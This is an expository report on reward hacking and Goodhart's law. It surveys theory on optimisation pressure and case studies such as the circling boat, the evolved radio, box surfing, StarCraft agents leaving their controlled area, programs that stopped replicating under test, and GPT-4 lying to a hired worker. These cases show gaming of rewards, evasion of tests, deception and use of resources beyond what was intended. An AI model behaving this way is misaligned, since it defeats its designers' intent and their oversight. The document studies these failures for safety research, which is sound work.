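Suppose an answer's proxy score U is its true quality V plus an error X. If V and X are independent and both follow bell curves, selecting for a high score always improves quality on average. Gao and colleagues show that the gain in score is split between quality and error in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of true quality. Errors like these cause the optimiser's curse, but they can't make average true quality peak and then fall as selection gets stronger.

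A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with gains and losses in financial markets. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when heavy-tailed errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed too, a model can reach any average score while staying as close as you like to its starting distribution, without its answers getting any better on average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

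Suppose the chance that a model's answer scores above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the probability of those answers to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and makes the model diverge from its original distribution by 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of answers that score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the model's answers stay the same, so quality hardly changes. Many developers penalise divergence during training to prevent reward hacking, but this change would barely increase the penalty.

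The proof shows that such a model exists, but a search would still have to find it, and drawing an answer with probability 10⁻¹⁸ takes about 10¹⁸ samples. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also consider a simpler search that keeps any answer scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the answers that pass returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieved nothing. Answers become worse than at the start only if large errors tend to go with low quality.

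The result is much better when errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls quickly as they get larger. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence lets true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also used an optimisation method to search for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best text they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't rule out better exploits among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

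With light tails and independence, there should be no peak, yet Gao and colleagues found one. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that independence fails, because whatever inflates the proxy score also tends to make an answer worse. For example, padding makes an answer worse but raises its score if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. They add that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

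### A geometric account of the turn

The true reward can also rise and then fall under increasing optimisation without any random error. To explain how, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy as a point in space. Each coordinate measures how often the policy takes a particular action in a particular state, with later actions counting for less. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further along it earn more reward.

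A cleaning robot shows the mechanism. Let x be how much more it tidies than it does now, and y how much more mess it hides. Its proxy reward, based on a ceiling camera, counts both equally and is x + y, while the owner's true reward is x − y/2. The robot has time for at most 1 extra unit of tidying but could do 3 extra units of hiding. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally. At x = 1 and y = 1, the true reward has risen from 0 to 0.5. The robot has then reached its tidying limit and can raise the proxy only by hiding more. As y increases to 3, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 while the true reward falls to −0.5.

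The true reward began to fall because the search had run out of changes that improved both it and the proxy, not because the proxy or the owner's wishes had changed. Under steepest ascent, each new step also raises the proxy by less for the same change in behaviour, so later steps are more likely to lower the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The worlds were small enough for the algorithm to calculate the best policy at any level of optimisation pressure, so weak search can't explain why the other four fifths didn't show this pattern. Even thorough optimisation of a wrong objective often didn't lower the true reward after the early gains.

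If designers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate when to stop. This stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. If designers underestimate the angle, the rule may stop too late. The theory also assumes a finite world and a search that follows something like steepest ascent, which describes much training fairly well but not a planner that jumps straight to a distant plan.

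### Gradual decline, sudden change and extreme plans

Harm can grow smoothly in one measurement and jump in another. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and the proxy's flaws affected a gradually larger share of the answers as pressure rose. The car in Pan and colleagues' experiment either joined the motorway or stayed on the slip road, with little in between. The geometric account is consistent with both patterns. True reward changes direction without jumping at a face of the solid, but a small change in the problem can move the best policy to a different corner. A rare exploit under reinforcement learning would also look sudden. In the invented example above, there is no sign of the exploit in the first million tries, and it takes over within the next 111,000.

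None of the behaviour in these experiments goes beyond a scoring exploit, the first of the four grades. The language models wrote worse answers, the search agent collected citations it didn't need, and the car blocked its own passengers. In Riverraid, some agents used a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level, letting them collect the reward for surviving without shooting, but they didn't alter the game.

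More optimisation pressure could hardly have produced anything worse in these experiments. Gao and colleagues' model could only write text for another model to score, and the traffic agent could only speed up or slow down. However large the search, neither had a plan for gaining power among its candidates. The experiments provide good evidence that a proxy can fail under modest pressure after a period of real improvement, but almost none about how an agent would behave if harmful plans were available to it.

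Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to fill that gap with a theorem. They note that most known reward hacking is benign, then consider an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a proxy for the outcomes its designers want. Unless the proxy carries enough information about those wishes, the agent's average result falls below a safety threshold. In the basic version, knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The information required is at least

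(1/p) × D

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

How worrying this is depends on the numbers. Suppose true rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would score about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits, which a large company could collect through comparisons worth one bit each. Marklund and colleagues get impossibly large requirements by assuming that describing a single good outcome takes terabytes and that an agent can rarely achieve any particular one. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. People's values are far more regular than that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object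 to most others.

The same paper proves that limited pressure can do better than none. Given any information, however little, some proxy and some level of pressure beat the best policy chosen without it, provided it matters which uninformed policy is chosen. This matches the early rise in the experiments, but the proof doesn't identify where designers should stop. The catastrophe theorem concerns an agent that has already found the best plan for its proxy, and none of the language models or traffic agents came close to doing that.

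## Case reports from evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning

Many of the best-known examples of reward hacking were accidents. Someone trained an agent or evolved a design for another purpose and noticed the exploit only when they looked at the result. In the experiments on optimisation pressure, by contrast, researchers mostly knew where the objective was flawed before they strengthened the search. The accidental cases therefore give some idea of what ordinary search finds when nobody has planted an exploit.

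### How researchers gathered the accounts

Most of the examples below come from two collections. One is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for which Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for people who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures on computers. They received 90 submissions and picked 32 accounts for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Roughly half concern flawed objectives or software bugs. The others are clever solutions that researchers welcomed, or parallels with biology.

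Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026 to cover the rest of machine learning. They posted a call on social media for examples of surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who had already told them a good story. They mostly left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts.

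Neither collection records how many runs produced nothing odd, so the same stories could come from a field where one run in ten goes wrong or one where one in ten thousand does. Exploits are also underreported. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, so a researcher who fixes an exploit and starts again often leaves no record of it. Exploits that nobody noticed are missing too. The accounts are therefore decent evidence of what a search can find and how it got there, but not of how often this happens.

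### Creatures that fell over and organisms that played dead

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like wriggle. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. Local search reaches this design easily because each small increase in height carries the creature slightly further as it falls, which raises its score, while a leg is of little use until the creature can coordinate it. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

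Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures became long poles with heavy heads. They toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air and improved the score nearly tenfold. Like the ban on blank translations, the new rule prevented one bad solution but allowed a similar one.

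Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. The programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

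In Ofria's experiment with evolving programs, mutants that happened to stop replicating during a test survived, and the others did not. This outwardly resembles Bostrom's worry about an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it, but the programs had no knowledge of Ofria. The case is a scoring exploit (grade 1), and it shows that a search can defeat a test without anything in the system planning to.

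### The circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes a search run on real electronics. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by opening and closing switches. An evolutionary algorithm searched over the possible connections and tested each candidate circuit on the board. The goal was an oscillator (a circuit that produces a steady wave) running at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell did not give the search any capacitors.

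At first he rewarded only oscillation, and the search got nowhere, because transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that chance almost never produces. So he also rewarded any output at all, even noise. For signals above 60 cycles per second the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target frequency. The ratio f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two thousandths of a second, and equals 1 if the frequency never changes.

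The first term made the problem solvable, because a circuit that amplified noise now scored higher than a silent one. It also made the exploit possible, in which some circuits used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals were sometimes steady enough over two thousandths of a second to earn the frequency reward as well. An oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, showed a weak output whose frequency jumped around.

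Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, rather than radios, within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell don't say how many circuits were radios or how many generations the radios took to evolve, so we can't work out how much search it took to find one.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. Some from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current escaped through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because a programmer would have had to think of including radio waves. The physical laboratory gave the search far more candidates than its designers had listed.

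The radio counts as boundary crossing (grade 3) as the grades are worded, because it used computers that had nothing to do with the task. But it only picked up their stray signals and couldn't control them. A search can evidently reach grade 3 without planning or causing harm.

### A boat going in circles

The boat in CoastRunners is the standard example of a scoring exploit. OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximize the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's description, in which the boat found an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

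Circling was easy to find because each extra target earned points immediately. According to DeepMind, those points also made circling the optimal policy, so even an exhaustive search would have produced it. Dharna and colleagues add that the boat probably wouldn't have circled on a course without the lagoon, so the exploit depended on the layout of the course as much as on the scoring.

The accounts also make the harmless error of describing CoastRunners as an Atari game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the work used Universe, the company's own software for training agents. The accounts also leave out how much training the boat needed.

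### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report a much better documented case in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents earned no reward for touching the objects. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

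Both teams learned by reinforcement learning against each other, so whenever one improved, the other faced a new problem.

| New strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
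| Seekers "surf" on boxes to reach the forts | About 380 million |

The hiders responded to surfing by locking every box before building. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the ramps were locked. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted chasing and fort building, but not surfing.

Surfing exploits a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the force works even when its feet are off the ground, so if it stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. The seeker has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grip it and push towards the fort. Most of these steps bring no reward until the seeker can see over the wall, which probably explains why surfing took another 270 million games to appear. But the seekers had already learned to climb ramps when that was rewarded directly, and surfing extended that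 skill.

The amount of search mattered a great deal. The standard set-up needed 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the locked-ramp stage. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience used for each training update to a quarter or an eighth, the runs never converged. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the arena was less varied. Someone who ran only the smaller versions might have concluded that the simulator had no such loophole.

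Surfing is a scoring exploit, but the hiders found something closer to tampering. They pushed ramps into a corner at the right angle, and a flaw in the physics sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game. In versions without a boundary, hiders also picked up an object to hide behind and ran away forever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would then always win, but Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported in its summary of the research that this happened only rarely. These are very different claims about how easy the exploit was to find. In the published version, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the play area.

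### Two exploits in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, separate learning agents each control one soldier in small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Untrained agents rarely win, so the designers also rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents fighting the Protoss learned to leave them alive, wait for their shields to recover, and then shoot the shields down again.

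This resembles the boat example. Agents already earn points for shooting at shields, and holding fire for a while lets them earn the same points again. The extra reward caused this scoring exploit.

In other early experiments, the researchers left out the extra rewards. The agents' results still improved, and training seemed to be working. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the soldiers and played fairly well, so the agents earned rewards for battles that it won. Leaving this area is far easier than learning to fight as a team, and an agent moving at random will sometimes do it.

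The designers did want the agents' side to win, so the objective in this second case was close to what they intended. The flaw was in the environment, and the team fixed it by changing how the software handled the boundary. Like the radio, this is a mild form of boundary crossing, because the agents succeeded by using a program that wasn't meant to help them. Dharna and colleagues don't report how much training either exploit took.

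### Playing the model of a game

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player for the shooting game Doom without letting it play Doom. They first trained neural networks to predict what the game would show next, to build a *world model*, a learned imitation of the game. They then searched for a good player, itself a tiny network, by testing candidates in this imitation. They used an evolutionary method that samples many settings for the network and shifts its next samples towards those that scored best.

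In the real game, monsters throw fireballs that the player has to avoid. Some of the players this search found moved in ways that kept the imaginary monsters from ever firing and made any fireball that began to form disappear. This is tampering, because the player made its surroundings malfunction instead of dodging. Dharna and colleagues quote Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation that the player could see the model's internal state as well as the picture on the screen, which made it easier to steer the model into situations it predicted badly.

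The trick fails in the real game, where monsters keep firing however the player moves. Like the planners in Turner's argument, the player exploited a flaw in its own evaluation, and many plans that rely on a model's faults will also fail in reality. Poor models therefore give some protection against elaborate plans for gaining power. This protection weakens as models improve, and a plan can still do damage before it fails.

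### Cheap attacks on a fixed opponent

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues deliberately looked for this kind of weakness. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play physical games against each other, such as one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. They stopped these robots from learning further and used reinforcement learning to train new opponents to beat them. The new opponents needed less than 3% as much training as the original robots had received.

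The attackers won without playing well. In the blocking game, the attacker dropped to the ground and lay in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it, so seeing the attacker had disrupted its play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues later attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and won more than 97% of games by leading it into blunders that a good amateur would avoid.

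A fixed opponent is an easy target because the attacker can practise on it millions of times and keep whatever works. In hide-and-seek, the other team kept learning too, and eventually learned to counter each new trick. Automated graders can also be fixed targets. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model judging the answers. The search also found prompts that led the second model to label safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work.

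Gleave's attackers have no grade because the researchers wanted them to find a way to win. They matter here because they show that very good average performance is weak evidence that a system will hold up against even a modest search for its weaknesses.

### What a weak search can reach

These searches tried variations and kept the ones that scored better, without understanding what they were exploiting. They could therefore find only exploits that this process could reach.

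A search is more likely to find a solution that is common among the candidates. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel so that the robot steers towards the light, but many of the evolved robots spun their way there instead. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning designs took up an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance and took up very little. A search will therefore usually find a spinner long before it finds a robot that steers properly. The spinners also coped better with differences between the robots, so spinning was a good solution and not an exploit, but an exploit that was as common would be just as easy to find.

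Search also finds exploits more easily when they are close to ordinary play. A team at the University of Freiburg used a decades-old evolutionary method to play the Atari game Q*bert. The method found that completing the first level in a particular sequence left the game stuck on that level while the score kept rising, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of a version of Q*bert hadn't known about the bug. But every player completes the first level, so the search only had to vary how it did so.

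A search can find a plan even when some of the steps toward it go unrewarded or lower its score. In one experiment with self-copying programs, about half of the populations evolved a complex logical function, and in two cases an ancestor of the successful program had a mutation that halved its fitness. An evolving population can cross a shallow dip like that if a useful mutation follows soon enough. Box surfing also required several unrewarded moves. These gaps were short, and the searches crossed them after an enormous number of tries.

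Finally, the search will use anything in its surroundings that affects the score, including things people would leave alone. In a real fusion reactor, a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the hot gas stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. According to Dharna and colleagues, the physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again, because the strain might have broken the machine. The team then retrained the controller without access to those coils.

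Whether a search uses a loophole depends on how hard the loophole is to find and on what else scores well. Half of Layzell's runs produced genuine oscillators although a radio solution was available, and the hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games before any of them surfed. Dharna and colleagues report both cases, but the cases don't support their further conclusion that a system will reach outside its intended limits if it can achieve its goal that way. Stronger search can find more loopholes, though, as when an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack found one that earlier algorithms had missed.

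### How extreme the exploits were

Nearly all the exploits in the two collections are scoring exploits or tampering. Tampering arises most easily when the candidates are computer programs, because a program may be able to access the files used to score it. In one program-repair experiment, for example, a candidate deleted the answers it was supposed to match. The radio and the StarCraft handover count as boundary crossing only in a technical sense.

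Only one of the cases involves outside people. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The model came up with the lie itself, but the researchers had suggested hiring somebody, provided the account and carried out the model's actions on the web. The case is therefore weak evidence that the model would have found the plan by itself.

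The grades also don't measure how much damage an exploit could do. The reactor controller's strategy was only a scoring exploit, because it used equipment that the designers had provided, but it could have wrecked an expensive machine.

None of the accounts describes anything close to a catastrophic plan. The editors wanted surprising stories, and in the later collection unsafe ones, so they are unlikely to have left out anything much worse that they knew of. The absence is therefore some evidence that the systems researchers were running did not produce such plans. It is much weaker evidence about agents with wide access to computers and people, because no catastrophic plan was available to a boat in a lagoon or ten transistors on a board.

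## Experiments in which search misses the best-scoring solution

The evolved radio and the circling boat are unexpected solutions that ordinary searches found. Other searches have made hundreds of thousands of tries without finding a solution that would have scored higher than any they kept. If such misses are common, a search could fail to find a disastrous plan even if that plan would score higher than every alternative.

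### How an objective can mislead a search

A *local optimum* is a candidate that scores better than everything close to it but worse than something further away. A local search that reaches one usually stays there. A search can also lack guidance because nearly every candidate earns the same score, usually zero. Researchers call this a *sparse reward*. The six steps needed to unscrew the ceiling camera were a small example.

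A *deceptive* objective is worse, because the score rises as the search moves away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free you first have to push them together, which looks like the wrong direction. The paper calls a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't solve it in a reasonable time. Deception in this sense depends on the search as well as the objective, so a problem can stop being deceptive when the algorithm is improved.

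### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a hard maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the search scored each network by how close to the goal its robot finished. Some dead ends were near the goal, so networks whose robots got stuck there scored well. To solve the maze, the search had to build on networks whose robots finished much further from the goal.

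A second version, *novelty search*, ignored the goal. It recorded where earlier robots had finished and scored each new robot by the average distance from where it finished to the nearest of those places. A third version assigned scores at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks, and the table shows how many runs reached the goal.

| Maze | Scored by closeness to goal | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
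|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, successful runs of novelty search took about 35,000 tests on average. The search for the goal was allowed seven times as many but failed in 37 of 40 runs, and its scores were no more useful than random ones. The highest score did go to a robot that reached the goal, but the scores along the way did not reliably guide the search there.

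Novelty search differs from exhaustive search because it treats all networks that finish in the same spot as equivalent, and an enclosed maze doesn't have many spots. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could score as novel indefinitely by wandering into the empty space outside, and the method's advantage almost vanished.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested harder mazes. In the most deceptive one, the search for the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. A related method, which rewards behaviour that departs from recent trends, succeeded in 67.

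### Games that rarely give points

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. In 2015, the DQN algorithm scored zero, never leaving the first room. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues later built Go-Explore, which averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it and tries random moves from there. An ordinary learner has to start from the beginning each time and may forget how to get back to where it was. Saving each advance helps in the same way as a tool that confirms each correct step of a program.

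In the main experiments, Go-Explore returned to a situation by reloading a saved copy of the game. An agent on a company's real network couldn't go back to an earlier state after an administrator noticed it, although it could practice in a simulated copy of the network if someone gave it one.

NetHack is an even harder game, in which a player must reach the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues explain that wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives a learner no usable signal. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's score, which rises as a player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. This exploited the scoring system and was probably also a local optimum,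 because going deeper earns more points only if the player can survive there.

Rewarding exploration doesn't always help, because novelty is also a proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played Pokémon Red and earned a reward whenever the screen looked unlike any it had seen. It left the first room quickly but then stopped in the starting town, where the animated flowers and water kept producing new images. Its developer fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens to earn the reward.

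### Two starting points in Minecraft

In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model to play Minecraft by imitating online videos of people playing. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. According to Dharna and colleagues, the search got caught in a glitch in the game's crafting system when it started from this model, but not when it started from a version trained further on the early part of the game.

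Here the starting distribution determined which optimum the search reached, whereas an exhaustive search would return the same answer from either starting point. This single comparison can't show whether narrower models are generally less likely to find exploits. But it does mean that a developer who tests one starting model can't assume that another will learn the same behaviour from the same reward.

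### What the base model would eventually write

Since 2025, researchers have similarly argued about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new answers or only make the base model's existing answers more common. If it only makes existing answers more common, developers could sample the base model many times to learn what training might find. Otherwise, that check could miss something important.

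The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 5 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Researchers then average over all the problems.

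Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one try per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. The table follows one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the problems it was trained on.

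| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Both trends can occur together if training makes a model reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another, and training changes these to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

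Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, another trained version of the same base model solved 19 problems, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of them. Lucky guesses don't explain the mathematics results, because when the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard school-level problems, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

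Two later papers support this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, taking the most likely word at each step, got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 tries at each. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues let a base model write answers but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' top choices differed. The substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

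The training method is part of the explanation. In a common algorithm called GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favours those that beat the group's average reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if every answer is wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. Yue and colleagues add that learning from human text helps a model write some answers good enough to earn a reward, but also keeps it from trying very different ones.

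This limits exploits that work on many problems less than it limits solutions to single problems. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems, taking 128 at each step and drawing eight answers to each. Over 450 steps, that makes 460,800 answers, or about 230 per problem. If the correct solution to one problem appears once in 10,000 tries, and training doesn't change those odds until it appears, it has about a 2% chance of appearing during training. An equally rare exploit that works on every problem would appear about 46 times at those odds.

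### Evidence that training can go further

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used made-up operations on strings of text. Their model could already perform each operation. After reinforcement learning, it could also apply them one after another in combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones than it had trained on. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they already do well.

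Reinforcement learning was less successful in other experiments. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability to combine steps if the model had first been given worked examples with two parts. Without such examples, the model made no progress, although it had the individual skills. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, training produced large gains on familiar kinds of problem but almost none on most problems that needed a new strategy.

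Longer training may explain some of the disagreement. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite a 2025 project called ProRL, which reported that models given prolonged training solved problems the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. They then trained a model in a small artificial setting where they could check every step. The model learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c", and then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within a limit on the length of its answer. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have made the answer too long, so the model had to combine several rules into one step.

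The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 tries. Combined steps became more common than single ones only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment could have missed the change. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on a task about simplifying logic circuits.

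A model could also cheat on the string task, because the reward depended on the format and the final symbol and could be earned with steps that broke the rules. Reinforcement learning produced few such steps. A simpler method, which imitated the model's own successful answers, produced many more because it copied the invalid steps along with the valid ones. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged any step that appeared more often in failures. It can therefore discourage an exploit that usually fails, even when the search has found it.

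*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains much of the conflict between these studies. Three small models learned to rotate a string of digits and to add three to its first digit, and performed each operation almost perfectly. None solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, with 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning did not help two of the models, but it raised the first-try success rate of the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48%. Gemma improved because it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning, as recorded in its training logs.

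Worked examples could supply the missing first successes. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had made no progress, solved 6% of the test problems after 100 examples of combined problems, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary reasoning problems. A teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond its limits, and reinforcement learning then strengthens what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

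Training needs at least an occasional success to build on, as both sides largely agree. But the model changes as it trains, so successes on easier problems can lead to successes on harder ones. Sampling the base model therefore shows where the search starts but doesn't set a firm limit on where it can end. Most of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks, and the largest models may behave differently.

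### From missed solutions to missed disasters

A catastrophic plan involves a long series of unrewarded steps, so it is more like winning NetHack than circling a lagoon for points. NetHack agents rewarded only for winning had nothing to learn from, even though they could die and restart any number of times. An agent trying to disempower humanity would get far fewer attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning is unlikely to find such a plan by trial and error if only complete success is rewarded.

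These experiments show that search can miss the best-scoring solution, but they are much weaker evidence that it will settle on something harmless. In the maze and in NetHack, the searches missed the solutions their designers wanted. But an exploit can be easier than the intended task, as it was for the StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield. A hard task may even make reward hacking more likely, because when the intended solution is out of reach, few of the solutions the search can find will outscore an easy exploit.

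Researchers also work to remove the barriers that keep search from finding good solutions, and their methods can uncover unwanted solutions too. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that used a method based on novelty search to find different ways for a simulated humanoid robot to walk. The team removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls. The robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet rarely touching the ground. The team had assumed that the robot could not move without using its feet.

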